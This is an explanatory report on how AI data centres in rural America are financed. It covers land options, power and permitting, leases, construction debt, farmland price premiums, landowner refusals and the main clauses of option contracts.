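# How AI data centres in rural America are financed: land, power, leases and debt

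## The parties, the stages and the money

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses the specialised chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. The chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so transformers, backup generators and cooling equipment take up much of the site. The United States had more than 3,000 working data centres of all kinds in February 2026, and *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026) counted over 1,500 more in development. Only 13% of the working data centres are in rural areas, compared with 67% of the planned ones.

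A large campus costs tens of billions of dollars. Several parties usually fund it in turn, and the largest sums come late, once the site has electricity, permits and a tenant.

### Who takes part

The chain starts with a landowner, often a farming family. The first buyer is usually a site developer, a company that gains control of land and prepares it for a data centre, often to sell it before construction begins. Site developers tend to start with a purchase option, a contract that gives the buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy at a set price before a set date. The utility must then agree to interconnection, meaning the study, approval and construction needed to connect a large user to the grid. The town or county must also grant entitlements, the zoning and permits that allow a data centre on the site. A site with a credible commitment of electricity, and usually with entitlements,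 is known in the trade as powered land.

The next party is the data-centre developer, which builds and owns data centres and leases them to tenants. The *2026 Data Center Development Report* from the law firm Foley & Lardner (Farris, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) lists both QTS and Tract as developers. But Tract mainly prepares land, while QTS puts up buildings and collects rent, so they risk different amounts of money.

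The usual tenant is a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run computing at the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. The hyperscaler's own customer is often an AI company. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have bought much of their computing from cloud providers instead of owning large data centres. The rent on a rural data centre can therefore depend indirectly on what an AI company's customers pay. Some AI companies rent instead from neoclouds, younger firms such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips and usually have weaker credit than hyperscalers.

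Lenders, mostly banks and private credit funds, pay for construction. Bond investors such as insurers and pension funds lend later, when the building is earning rent and the debt can run for many years.

Most of these parties deal with a project company. In the usual transaction, according to Foley's *Data Center Development Series*, the developer sets up this separate legal entity to buy the land, borrow, build and sign the lease. If the project fails, creditors largely cannot reach the developer's other assets, and the lender has a claim on one property that is kept separate from the developer's other debts. Hyperscalers often insist that the project company own the land outright, because if it only rented the land, a dispute between the developer and the landowner could put the tenant's data centre at risk.

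Not every campus involves all of these parties. A hyperscaler can buy farmland and build on it with its own money, without an outside landlord or a project loan.

### What a megawatt costs

All the parties to a data centre project measure its size in megawatts. A megawatt is a million watts, a rate of electricity use. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt, which Quartz (2026) compares to the output of a large nuclear plant. A single development needs 100 to 500 megawatts or more, according to Foley. The parties measure power because tenants pay for it, and a finished hall without electricity earns nothing. Adventures in CRE's *Data Center Development Model*, a financial template for property analysts, calculates rent by the kilowatt rather than the square foot. Lenders and investors also use power to decide how much capital to provide.

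A price per megawatt is hard to interpret without knowing which power it counts. Leases generally count the power that reaches the computers, while a utility also has to supply power for cooling and other losses. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that the total is 1.14 times the computing power, so 1,000 megawatts of computing needs about 1,140 from the grid.

In May 2026 Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, or $38 million a megawatt. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put it at $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. A rough calculation from other sources supports the lower total. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of land, building and cooling.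 Racks in new AI facilities draw upwards of 120 kilowatts each, according to *Powered Land* (2026) by the property investment manager CBRE IM. A megawatt can therefore power about eight racks, which would cost about $36 million to deploy.

That money buys land, buildings with their power equipment, and chips. These are financed differently because their costs and lifespans differ so much.

Land is the smallest item by far. If a one-gigawatt campus takes 1,000 acres at $100,000 an acre, both round, illustrative numbers, the land costs $100 million, about a quarter of one percent of $38 billion. Land does not wear out, and a lender can sell it if the project fails, though perhaps only at a farm price.

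Buildings and power equipment come to roughly $13 billion, much of it for generators, transformers, backup power and cooling. That is a third of $38 billion, since Carpinelli and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the cost of a deployed rack to the hardware itself, and it is close to the older Epoch figure of $14 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent, gives its data centres useful lives of seven to 40 years, according to remarks to investors reproduced in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

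Chips and the equipment around them account for the other $25 billion. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, but nobody knows how long they will actually last. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years. This uncertainty makes the equipment poor collateral for a bank loan repaid over 15 or 20 years. The landlord's loan therefore usually covers the land and the building, while the hyperscaler buys the chips with its own cash or on its own credit. Neoclouds have less cash and credit, and CoreWeave has borrowed against its chips.

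### From option to bond

The table shows the stages of a leased project for the same hypothetical one-gigawatt, 1,000-acre campus. The sums are order-of-magnitude estimates based on the figures above.

| Stage | What happens | Who has money at risk | Rough amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of land | Site developer signs options with landowners | Site developer: option payments, surveys, legal work | A small part of the $100 million land price |
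| Power and permits | Utility studies the connection; local government decides on zoning | Site developer: studies, deposits, sometimes the land itself. Utility: any grid works that deposits do not cover | Up to $100 million for land, plus grid costs |
| Lease | Hyperscaler commits for 15 to 20 years | Hyperscaler: future rent. Data-centre developer: damages if it delivers late | Perhaps $25 billion of rent over 15 years |
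| Construction loan | Lenders advance money as the building goes up | Lenders, and the data-centre developer's own equity | About $13 billion between them |
| Long-term refinancing | New long-term debt pays off the construction loan | Bond investors, and whatever equity the developer leaves in | Up to about $13 billion |
| Chips, bought as halls open | Hyperscaler installs its servers | Hyperscaler, and those who lend to it as a company | About $25 billion |

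The annual rent of $1.7 billion comes from Epoch AI's model, which spreads the cost of a facility, here $13 billion, over its life at about 13% a year. A landlord with a strong tenant can borrow more cheaply than that rate assumes and may charge less. Still, the total rent a hyperscaler promises is of the same order as the landlord's total spending, so lenders study the lease before they study the building.

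The early stages involve little money but a high chance of losing it. Farris and colleagues surveyed more than 100 people in the industry, and 48% picked regulation and permitting as the stage where deals most often stall or break down because the parties don't cooperate. The same share named energy among the greatest obstacles to a successful project, while only 6% named the availability of capital. A site developer whose rezoning fails can let the option lapse and lose what it spent on fees and studies. The landowner keeps the land and the option payments, but may have turned down other buyers in the meantime.

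A construction lender would lose more money by walking away, so it asks for much more before it commits. Foley warns that a developer may accept an unfinished power commitment when it buys land, but a lender will not. A letter of intent from the utility is typically not enough. The lender also wants insurable title, and it closely examines any clause that would let the tenant leave or stop paying if power arrives late. This kind of lending is project finance, in which the loan is repaid from one project's income and the lender has little or no claim on the sponsor's other assets.

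### How much the hyperscalers are spending

After first-quarter results, CBRE IM put 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $740 billion to $760 billion. The latest company figures, from the end of October, are higher when the same companies are compared. Fitzgerald puts the total without Oracle at $720 billion to $740 billion: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta. In *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, Chang (2026) describes the total for these four companies as nearly three times its level two years earlier.

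Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports a larger figure of up to $828 billion for five companies. The fifth is SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI and expects to spend up to $88 billion. Without SpaceX, the upper figure is $740 billion, the top of Fitzgerald's range.

None of these totals measures spending on American data centres alone. They include chips, sites abroad and, in Amazon's case, a large business outside computing. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion total in the third quarter. The totals also leave out much of what other companies build for hyperscalers. On top of its spending for the year, Alphabet reported $152 billion of obligations, including leases that had not yet begun.

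According to Fitzgerald, the four companies had $62 billion left after capital spending in the 12 months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in. A hyperscaler in that position has good reason to lease a data centre from a landlord who borrows to build it.

### Why the building moved to farmland

Seets and Radde use the Census Bureau's definition of "rural". According to KQ2, a local broadcaster, this definition includes thinly settled land on the edge of metropolitan counties and is less strict than a county-based one. Their count of planned data centres also includes "land banked" sites, where a company holds land but may never build. Still, 39% of the planned sites are in counties with no data centre, so the shift to rural areas is not just a result of how sites are classified.

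Developers choose sites mainly for access to electricity. CBRE IM cites figures showing that a campus takes one to three years to build, while new transmission lines and substations take five to 15. A site beside a high-voltage line with spare capacity can therefore open years before one that needs new lines. Foley adds that developers look for land near existing substations because every mile of new line may need another neighbour's consent. The need for a grid connection does not in itself favour the countryside. McHugh (2026), in *Data Centers*, an article for Colorado's municipal league, describes a New York University study that found existing data centres overwhelmingly in or near towns, where connections were easy. But transmission lines also cross a great deal of farmland, and the largest campuses cover thousands of acres. A developer can assemble that much land far more readily from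 a few farms than from hundreds of suburban lots.

In *Why Are Data Centers Moving Into Rural Areas?*, Trock (2026) gives cheap land and affordable utilities as the reasons. Both help, but neither looks decisive for the hyperscaler that will use the site. Land is less than 1% of the cost of the campus in the example above. At the prices and usage Epoch AI assumes, electricity for a gigawatt comes to about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the yearly cost. A hyperscaler would lose more from a year's delay than it could save on either. Cheap land matters more to the site developer, whose profit depends on the difference between the price of farmland and the price of powered land.

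Opposition near cities is the hardest reason for rural siting to assess. Montgomery County, Maryland, outside Washington, approved an 18-month moratorium on permits for data centres with a demand of at least 25 megawatts, according to S&P Global. Oklahoma City blocked new applications in April 2026. Tilton's *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (2026) found that only a quarter of nearly 700 proposed or enacted local bans, pauses and other restrictions were in rural areas. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide for campaigners, warns that developers may respond by moving to a neighbouring district with weaker rules. That is plausible, but Tilton offers the simpler explanation that cities have more restrictions because they have had data centres for longer. The timing also suggests that bans are not a main cause of rural siting, since two-thirds of planned sites were already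 rural in February 2026, before Oklahoma City and many other places had acted.

Developers can no longer count on rural counties to accept data centres. Tilton found 151 restrictions already in force in rural areas, across 34 states. Hatfield (2026) reports in *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* that voters in at least 38 jurisdictions chose to limit or ban data centres in the November 2026 elections. If a site developer holds options on several farms, such a vote can make them all worthless before any bank has lent money.

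## Why farmland sells for many times its farm value

American cropland was worth an average of $6,020 an acre in 2026. Data-centre developers have offered farmers from about $40,000 to more than $120,000 an acre, and land with electricity already secured can sell for several times that. Developers can pay more than farmers because their limit depends on the rent a technology company will pay for a finished data centre, while a farmer can pay only what crops will earn back.

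### What an acre is worth as farmland

The usual way to value farmland is to divide a year's rent by a capitalisation rate, which is the rent an investor will accept as a share of the purchase price:

*Farm value per acre = yearly rent per acre ÷ capitalisation rate*

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes average cropland rents and prices. Tenants paid an average of $160 an acre in 2026, according to AgriNews (2026). USDA's *Land Values 2026 Summary* (2026) puts the average price at $6,020 an acre. This is the first time the average has passed $6,000, according to Farm Policy News' *US Cropland Tops $6,000 per Acre for First Time in 2026* (2026). Dividing the rent by the price gives a capitalisation rate of 2.7%.

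Investors accept such a low rate because they also expect the land to gain value. Cropland rose 3.3% over the year, which brings the total return to about 6% before property tax and other costs. An investor who expected no growth and wanted 6% from rent alone would pay only about $2,700 an acre. So more than half the price of ordinary cropland depends on buyers expecting it to gain value, and near a growing town that is partly because of the chance that it will be used for houses or warehouses. Pasture rents for $16.50 an acre and sells for $2,000, an even lower rate of 0.8%, which is hard to explain by grazing alone.

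The averages also vary with place and method. USDA values cropland at $4,670 an acre in Georgia, $8,600 in Indiana and $10,700 in Iowa. Purdue University (2026), which surveys appraisers, lenders and others who follow the market, estimates $12,121 for average farmland in Indiana. An offer of $80,000 an acre there is about nine times USDA's figure but less than seven times Purdue's, so a claim that a developer paid "ten times the farm price" depends on which estimate of the farm price is used.

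### What the same acre is worth to a data-centre developer

A developer works backwards from the finished project. Residual land value is the most it can pay for land after covering every other cost and earning the return it requires:

*Residual land value = value of the finished project − all other costs − required return*

A data centre lease signed in July 2026 provides realistic figures for rent. CleanSpark, a Bitcoin miner that has moved into data centres, will lease 175 megawatts of computing space in Sandersville, Georgia, to a large technology company that it has not named. CleanSpark (2026) expects $6.6 billion of rent over 20 years, an average of $330 million a year, or about $157 per kilowatt a month. The lease is triple net, so the tenant also pays the property tax, insurance and maintenance, and CleanSpark expects to keep nearly all of the rent.

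At that rate, the hypothetical campus of 1,000 megawatts on 1,000 acres would bring in $157 million a month. One megawatt an acre is a reasonable assumption, since CleanSpark's land in Texas has 718 acres for up to 885 megawatts. Less than three weeks' rent would cover the $100 million price of the campus's land, even though $100,000 an acre is nearly 17 times the average for cropland.

The $157 average overstates what the landlord receives at first, because the rent rises every year. CleanSpark did not announce the size of the increases, but it expects a total of $11.6 billion if the tenant stays for ten more years. That total implies increases of about 3% a year, if the extra years are on the same terms. Rent would then start at about $117 per kilowatt a month and reach about $205 in the twentieth year. The hypothetical campus would earn $117 million in its first month, still more than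 the cost of the land.

The price a developer can pay for land depends on this rent and the return it requires. Developers often express that return as a yield on cost, the first year's rent divided by everything they spend. CleanSpark estimates costs of $10 million to $12 million a megawatt, so suppose the larger campus costs $11 billion without land and earns $1.4 billion in rent in its first year. A developer that requires a 12% yield can spend $11.7 billion in all, which leaves $0.7 billion for land, or about $700,000 an acre. If it accepts 11%, it can pay about $1.8 million an acre. If it requires 13%, the project falls short even if the land is free. These yields are illustrative, but they show that a modest change in rents, building costs or interest rates can double residual land value or eliminate it, because it is a small difference between two very large sums.

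The developer, like its tenant, usually loses more from a delay than it could save on land. Suppose it has spent $11 billion on a campus that stands idle waiting for electricity. If that money costs 8% a year, each month of waiting costs about $73 million, and six weeks cost as much as the land. A delay before construction starts is cheaper because the developer has spent little of the money. Late delivery can also endanger the lease. CleanSpark warns investors that missing its milestones could reduce its rent or end the agreement.

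These sums don't apply to most farmland, because it has no prospect of getting enough electricity. In *Rise of the Data Center 'Wildcatters'* (Pascus, 2026), Curt Holcomb, a vice chairman at the property broker JLL, says Texas had received requests for more than 400 gigawatts on a grid of about 100. Most of those requests cannot succeed. Holcomb has also had calls from farmers in far West Texas who hoped that a transmission line across their land made it suitable for a data centre, and he advised one to keep farming.

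The low odds help explain why offers for unprepared farms are so far below $700,000 an acre. If a developer expects one site in ten to get power, an unprepared acre is worth about $70,000 to it, before subtracting the cost of seeking power. That is within the range farmers report, though the one-in-ten chance is only a guess. Developers can also offer more than that because they can let a purchase option lapse, so a farmer offered $70,000 an acre may have only a small chance of being paid.

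The price also depends on competition. A buyer who could afford $700,000 an acre has no reason to pay it if the next bidder would stop at $30,000. On the edge of a town, that next bidder is often a housebuilder. Ryan Marshall, chief executive of the housebuilder PulteGroup, says data-centre buyers have tripled and quadrupled the residual land value of some sites once destined for housing (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *What data center companies are spending for Georgia land might shock you*, 2026). Where two data-centre developers want the same site, the price can move much closer to the most either can afford.

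### How the price rises as a site is prepared

The price of an acre rises in steps as land leaves farming and gains zoning, electricity and water. The prices below come from surveys, reported deals and professional estimates. They include an appraiser's range from *Data Centers Reshape Farmland Values Across the Southeast* (Burnette, 2026) and offers collected in *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids For Land* (Farm Policy News).

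| Land | Date | Price per acre | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US cropland | 2026 | $6,020 | USDA |
| Average Indiana farmland | June 2026 | $12,121 | Purdue University |
| Indiana "transition" land, on its way out of farming | June 2026 | $27,260 | Purdue University |
| Working farms, offers from data-centre developers | 2025 to early 2026 | $40,000 to over $120,000 | Farm Policy News |
| Data-centre land in the Southeast, depending on infrastructure | August 2026 | $250,000 to $1 million | Burnette |
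| Land Microsoft bought on Atlanta's south side | 2024 | About $356,000 | Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Rural land with power and water secured, JLL estimate | July 2026 | About $1.1 million | Pascus |
| Old data centre on 39 acres in Alpharetta, Georgia | August 2025 | $6.5 million, with the building | Atlanta Journal-Constitution |

Holcomb of JLL estimated that empty rural land worth $2 a square foot three years earlier could be worth $25 once a site developer had secured transmission lines and water. That is a rise from about $87,000 to $1.1 million an acre. But average cropland costs about 14 cents a square foot. Holcomb's starting price is 14 times that, so he was probably describing land that buyers already saw as development land. His estimate is also a broker's round number rather than an average of sales.

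Prepared rural sites have often sold for less. Amazon paid about $275,000 an acre in Lamar County, Georgia, and Vantage paid about $105,000 an acre for its site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, with 1.3 gigawatts of power secured. Owners hope for more than these prices. Grant Goldman of the developer Ambrose Property Group told Pascus that farmers and speculators approach power companies and argue that land once worth $20,000 an acre is now worth $400,000 because a council could zone it for a data centre. Even if the council did so, the land would still need a supply of electricity.

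Land is most expensive in established markets. Arkansas Farm Bureau's *Balancing Data Center Growth with American Agriculture* puts land in high-demand regions at up to millions of dollars an acre. Northern Virginia has long been the best known of these markets, and the Atlanta suburbs, where the Alpharetta sale took place, are another. The Alpharetta property sold for about $63 million in 2022 and $253 million three years later, even though the new owner will probably replace or upgrade the 16-year-old building. The buyer got a site that already had permission for a data centre, so no neighbour could block a rezoning.

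Density explains part of the gap in land prices between such places and the countryside. A developer buys land by the acre but charges rent by the kilowatt, so if it can fit five megawatts on an acre instead of one, and each megawatt is equally profitable, it can pay five times as much for the acre. Rural campuses spread out because land is cheap, so their price per acre looks low even when their price per megawatt is not.

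### Why some owners refuse

An owner's reservation price is the lowest price at which they would sell. For an investor who holds farmland only for its return, it should be close to farm value. A farming family may want more, to make up for losing a home, a business and land it meant to pass on. A private developer cannot force anyone to sell, so it has to pay at least the reservation price of each owner whose land it needs.

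The best-known refusal comes from Mason County, Kentucky, where Ida Huddleston and her daughter, Delsia Bare, raise cattle on 1,200 acres. Reports of the offer differ. Farm Policy News, quoting *The Guardian*, describes an offer of more than $33 million for 650 acres in May 2025, or about $51,000 an acre. AgWeb's *Land Rush* gives $26 million for 600 acres, or about $43,000 an acre. Probably the developer made more than one offer, or the reports draw the boundary differently within the family's land. The reported prices are six to eight times the Kentucky cropland average of $6,630 an acre.

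Bare refused because, she said, $26 million "really doesn't buy anything that you need". To her, nothing the money could buy would make up for losing the land, so a higher bid might not have changed her answer. At least five of Huddleston's neighbours also refused, including one whom the developer's representatives had told to name any price.

Secrecy gives owners another reason to hold back. The men who visited Huddleston would not say who their client was or what it planned to build unless she signed a non-disclosure agreement. Tim Grosser, another Kentucky farmer, faced the same condition before he turned down $10 million for 250 acres. Owners who do not know who the buyer is cannot work out what the land is worth to that buyer. An organiser quoted by Ambrook, a farming publication, argues that companies want these agreements to keep sellers from finding out if the next landowner is getting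 double.

Refusing a first offer can be good bargaining. In Boone County, Indiana, a lawyer offered Wanda Garst about $30,000 an acre for her 92-acre farm, roughly three times its market value. The lawyer did not name the buyer, which was the state's development agency. Indianapolis Business Journal's *IEDC paying premium for farmland for Boone County tech district* found that the agency paid other owners an average of about $73,000 an acre for farmland in 2022. Garst said she would not sell at any price, but a neighbour willing to sell for $40,000 an acre would also have done well to refuse the first offer.

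Data center developers offered Mervin Raudabaugh, a farmer in his eighties outside Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, $60,000 an acre for 261 acres, or $15.7 million (Ma, 2026, *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers*). In December 2025 he instead sold the development rights to the Lancaster Farmland Trust for just under $2 million. He still owns the land, but it can be used only for farming.

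Protecting the farm cost Raudabaugh about $11 million, less than headlines implied by comparing the trust's $2 million payment with the developers' $15.7 million offer. At Pennsylvania's average of $9,800 an acre for cropland, his farm would still be worth about $2.6 million to another farmer, which brings his total to $4.6 million with the trust's payment. The sale to the trust also binds future owners, whereas an heir could have gone back to the developers if Raudabaugh had only turned them down.

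Refusals probably get more attention than sales, and nobody seems to have counted either. In Salem Township, Pennsylvania, 96 families sold to data-centre developers. Raudabaugh himself said that other families could not turn down such an offer when farming costs are high and crop prices low. A farmer who has debts, or who is about to retire with no savings except the land, may be willing to sell for much less than a neighbour with identical fields.

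### The evidence from Indiana

When some owners in a county sell at several times farm value, others may start to ask for more. The most direct evidence comes from LEAP, a development district in Boone County, north-west of Indianapolis. The state agency that approached Garst began buying farmland there in late 2021, and the state announced the project in the second quarter of 2022. By early 2023 the agency had bought or contracted to buy about 9,000 acres.

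*State-Led Land Acquisition and Farmland Prices* (Kunwar, Fiechter and colleagues, 2026) estimates LEAP's effect on prices from individual farmland sales in Indiana between 2016 and 2024. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in prices in one place with the change elsewhere over the same period. In the simplest version, prices rose by about 34% in neighbouring counties after the announcement and by about 88% in Boone County. If Boone's prices would otherwise have risen by the same percentage as its neighbours', LEAP made them about 40% higher than they would have been (1.88 ÷ 1.34 = 1.40).

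The researchers ran four versions and describe the increase as roughly 40% in all of them, but their coefficients imply a wider range. The study appears to measure price in natural logarithms, since one of its baseline values, 9.23, corresponds to a plausible $10,200 an acre. On that scale, a coefficient *b* means a proportional price change of *e^b* − 1.

| Comparison counties | Adjusted for year and county | Coefficient | Implied increase |
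|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring | No | 0.338 | 40% |
| Neighbouring | Yes | 0.358 | 43% |
| Rest of Indiana | No | 0.458 | 58% |
| Rest of Indiana | Yes | 0.438 | 55% |

Comparing prices with those in neighbouring counties may understate LEAP's effect, because LEAP may have raised prices there too. Kunwar and colleagues estimate that it raised them by about 7% relative to the rest of the state, but the evidence is weak. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 16%.

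Even the main result is less certain than it looks, because only one county received the project. Anything else that raised land prices in Boone County after 2022, such as faster suburban growth around Indianapolis, would count as an effect of LEAP. Kunwar and colleagues show that Boone's prices moved in step with its neighbours' before the announcement, but this cannot rule out a local change that happened at the same time as the announcement. The standard errors are also likely to be too small, because the usual way of calculating them works badly with a single treated county. A useful check would be to repeat the analysis as if each of Indiana's other counties had received the project, and see how often a jump this large appears by chance.

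A more serious doubt is whether the sample includes the state's own purchases. Kunwar and colleagues used arm's-length sales, meaning sales between unrelated parties, which can include a farmer's sale to a state agency. They do not say whether they removed such sales. The agency paid more than six times the market price. If its purchases made up between a fifth and a quarter of Boone County's sales after the announcement, they could account for the entire estimated increase even if no other farm's price changed. Few farms come up for sale in one county in any year, so a share that large is possible. The study found that the increase lasted, but state purchases could also explain that, since the agency still had about 7,400 acres under contract in early 2023 and would have completed many of those purchases later.

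LEAP also began as a manufacturing district rather than a data-centre site. Its first big investor, the drug company Eli Lilly, planned to invest $2.1 billion and create 500 permanent jobs. Meta broke ground on a data centre there only in February 2026, after the study's data end. That campus will cost more than $10 billion and support about 300 permanent jobs, according to the State of Indiana's *Gov. Braun Breaks Ground on $10B Meta Data Center Campus* (2026). Factories bring more workers for each dollar invested, and those workers need houses, so a manufacturing district may raise nearby land prices more. But Inside INdiana Business' *Meta’s planned $800M investment in Lebanon could lead to $4.8B, mayor says* reports that work on the Meta deal began more than two years before the announcement, so the talks probably overlapped with the study period.

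The finding most applicable to data centres is that one sale can affect the next. Kunwar and colleagues argue that highly visible purchases gave other owners a new price to ask for, and that public plans led buyers to expect development. A developer that buys through lawyers and non-disclosure agreements is trying to prevent this. Its purchases should affect neighbouring prices later than LEAP's did, once deeds and planning applications reveal the project.

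### Prices, taxes and rents further away

Any effect of data centres on farmland prices across whole regions is small. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's survey of farm lenders in Iowa and most of Illinois, Indiana, Wisconsin and Michigan's Lower Peninsula found no change in farmland values in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (AgriNews, *Year over year farmland values flat*, 2026). Several lenders said that investment in data centres, solar and wind farms had helped to hold values up, according to Farm Policy News' *Inflation-Adjusted Midwest Farmland Values Fall Most Since 2016*. They may be right, but the survey does not measure how much data centres contributed.

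Purdue University's figures are also evidence against a general boom. The price of Indiana's "transition" land fell 6.1% in the year to June 2026, more than the price of average farmland. If developers were bidding up land across the state, transition land should show the increase first. The areas involved are too small to move a statewide average. USDA's figures imply that Indiana has about 14.5 million acres of farmland, and LEAP's 9,000 acres are less than 0.1% of that.

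The tax system can still spread higher prices from one county to another. Under section 1031 of the federal tax code, a landowner who sells at a profit can defer capital gains tax by using the proceeds to buy similar property, normally within 180 days. Johnny Klemme, a farmland broker, told the Indianapolis Business Journal about sellers in Boone County who sold 80 acres and bought 160 elsewhere. Such buyers have a lot of cash and a deadline, so they may outbid local farmers. This could also explain why prices in the counties around Boone rose after a delay and then fell back, although Kunwar and colleagues did not test for it.

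Individual sales can suggest a larger effect than the surveys do. In AgWeb's *The Silicon Scramble*, a dairy farmer cites land in north-eastern Wisconsin that sold for $23,000 an acre, three times the state's average for cropland. The article links such prices to data centres but does not identify the buyer, and good land near a town can sell for that much for other reasons.

House prices near data centres are a poor guide to farmland prices. In *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents*, a student thesis on Virginia and Texas, Liu (2026) compared homes within 1.5 miles of a completed data centre with homes five to ten miles away. The average effect was close to zero, which Liu attributes to the mix of cases in the sample. A developer assembling hundreds of acres has little use for a house on a small plot, and the homeowner has to live with any noise. But the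 owner of a neighbouring farm might hope to sell to the next project.

Ambrook also reports a complaint that data-centre buyers push up property values until the farmers who stay struggle to pay their property tax. That can happen with a farmhouse, or with land that does not qualify for farmland tax treatment. But many states tax working farmland on the income it can earn from crops instead of its market price, so a nearby sale at $100,000 an acre need not raise the tax on it.

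The effect on farm rents is even less clear. The Arkansas Farm Bureau argues that the hope of development raises rents as well as purchase prices. The effect on purchase prices is easy to explain, but a tenant's rent depends on what the crop will earn, which a possible data centre does not increase. An owner waiting for a developer may even rent the land out cheaply to keep it in use, though probably on a short lease that gives the tenant little security. Rents are more likely to rise after a campus takes thousands of acres out of farming and the displaced tenants have to bid for what remains. Average cropland rent fell by $1 in 2026 and was still 15% higher than in 2020, but these national figures cannot show whether data centres are raising rents locally, because they include the many counties where no developer has made an offer.

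## Option contracts and the assembly of parcels

A site developer usually buys an option to purchase a farm rather than the farm itself, because most sites never get enough electricity and buying every promising one would leave it with a lot of overpriced farmland. The option costs much less than the land, and the developer uses the option period to find out whether the utility can supply power, whether the county will allow a data centre and whether the soil can support one. If any of the answers is no, the developer loses only its option payments and the cost of its studies. The landowner must sell if the developer decides to buy.

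A purchase contract with a long inspection period works much like an option at first. The Economic Development Corporation of Clark County's *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2026) covers 991 acres in Arkansas at $11,500 an acre, or about $11.4 million. The buyer, a Georgia company called DC DevCo, could withdraw for any reason within 120 days. It owed a $200,000 deposit, of which $50,000 was non-refundable immediately and another $50,000 became non-refundable every 30 days. Withdrawing on the last day would have cost it less than 2% of the price. If it stayed, it owed a second $200,000 and had to complete the purchase by the end of September 2026, provided the seller met its own obligations. An option usually gives the developer longer to decide and never obliges it to buy.

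### The main clauses

Developers ask for long option terms because utility studies and rezoning can take years. McEowen (2026), in *Legal and Property Rights Issues Associated with Data Centers*, gives the example of a three-year option and advises farmers to insist on a definite expiry date. Lowndes' *Beyond Price Per Acre*, a law firm's guide mainly for Florida landowners, suggests a shorter first period that the developer can pay to extend. The developer must then decide before each payment whether the site is still worth keeping, so the landowner is released sooner from an option on land with no prospect of becoming a data centre.

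McEowen also recommends nonrefundable option payments that rise over time. Developers usually want the payments to count toward the purchase price, as both deposits do in Clark County. This costs the landowner money only if the sale goes through, when the landowner receives a far larger sum. If the project fails, the payments are all the landowner gets, so their size and whether they are refundable are more important to negotiate than whether they count toward the price.

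A fixed purchase price favours the developer. If land values rise, the developer can buy at the old price, and if they fall, it can walk away or ask for a discount. Lowndes suggests a price that rises when the site reaches a milestone, such as a commitment from the utility. The landowner then doesn't have to choose between a low price now and a powered-land price that the site may never justify.

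Conditions, such as a satisfactory power study, add little to an option because the developer is already free not to buy. They matter more in a purchase contract, where a vague condition about electricity can let the buyer withdraw long after its deposit should have committed it to the purchase. Lowndes accepts that buyers need a condition about electricity, but advises sellers to define what evidence the buyer must seek and by when.

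The landowner often has to sign applications to the utility or the county, and can refuse to do so without more money. A developer with exclusive rights can wait until late in the process and then demand a lower price. Lowndes calls this the hold-up problem and recommends a specific list of what the landowner must do, with the developer paying the costs. Under the Clark County contract, if the deal fails, the seller can require DC DevCo to hand over its studies, plans and permit applications without charge, which could make the land easier to sell to someone else.

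Crews who enter a working farm to drill soil samples may flatten crops, break buried drainage pipes or leave a gate open. McEowen warns that a farmer can lose a substantial amount even if the developer never buys, and recommends that the contract specify who pays for each kind of damage. The contract should also let the farmer plant, harvest, graze livestock and take part in federal farm programmes until closing, the day the land changes hands. In Clark County the buyer must give 48 hours' notice of a visit and restore the land afterwards. The buyer must also cover up to $250,000 of crop losses if the seller has to end a tenant farmer's lease early, whether or not the sale goes through.

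Assignment, the transfer of a contract to another party, matters a great deal to site developers because it lets them sell an option at a profit without buying the land. The landowner may then face a buyer with less money or a worse reputation. McEowen wants meaningful limits on assignment. Lowndes thinks a complete ban would drive away serious buyers, and proposes letting the developer transfer the contract freely to its affiliates, with notice. The developer would stay liable unless the landowner agreed otherwise or the new buyer met an agreed standard.

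Lowndes also suggests that landowners ask for an extra payment if the developer resells within a set period. The wording matters because, if the payment is due only when the developer resells the land, the developer would not owe it after assigning the option or selling the company that holds it.

Some developers want to buy in phases, purchasing part of the farm now and keeping an option on the rest. This saves them money if demand is lower than expected. But the developer could buy the fields beside the road and the power line and leave the landowner with fields that have poor access or drainage. The first phase may also make the remaining land more valuable, but the owner won't benefit if the contract has already fixed the later price. Lowndes recommends fees for reserving the later phases and a higher price for each one.

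### A three-year option on 1,000 acres

Suppose a site developer takes a three-year option to buy 1,000 acres for $40,000 an acre, or $40 million in total. It pays the landowner $300 an acre for the first year, $500 for the second and $700 for the third, a total of $1.5 million that counts toward the price. It also spends $1 million a year on studies, lawyers and applications. Without a data centre, the land is worth $6,000 an acre. These numbers are illustrative, and the example leaves out interest and tax.

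| Outcome | Site developer | Landowner |
|---|---|---|
| Project dies after one year | Loses $1.3 million | Keeps the land and $0.3 million |
| Project dies after three years | Loses $4.5 million | Keeps the land and $1.5 million |
| Land doubles to $80,000 an acre and the developer buys | Gains $37 million | Receives $40 million |
| The same, but the landowner gets 20% of the gain on resale | Gains $29 million | Receives $48 million |

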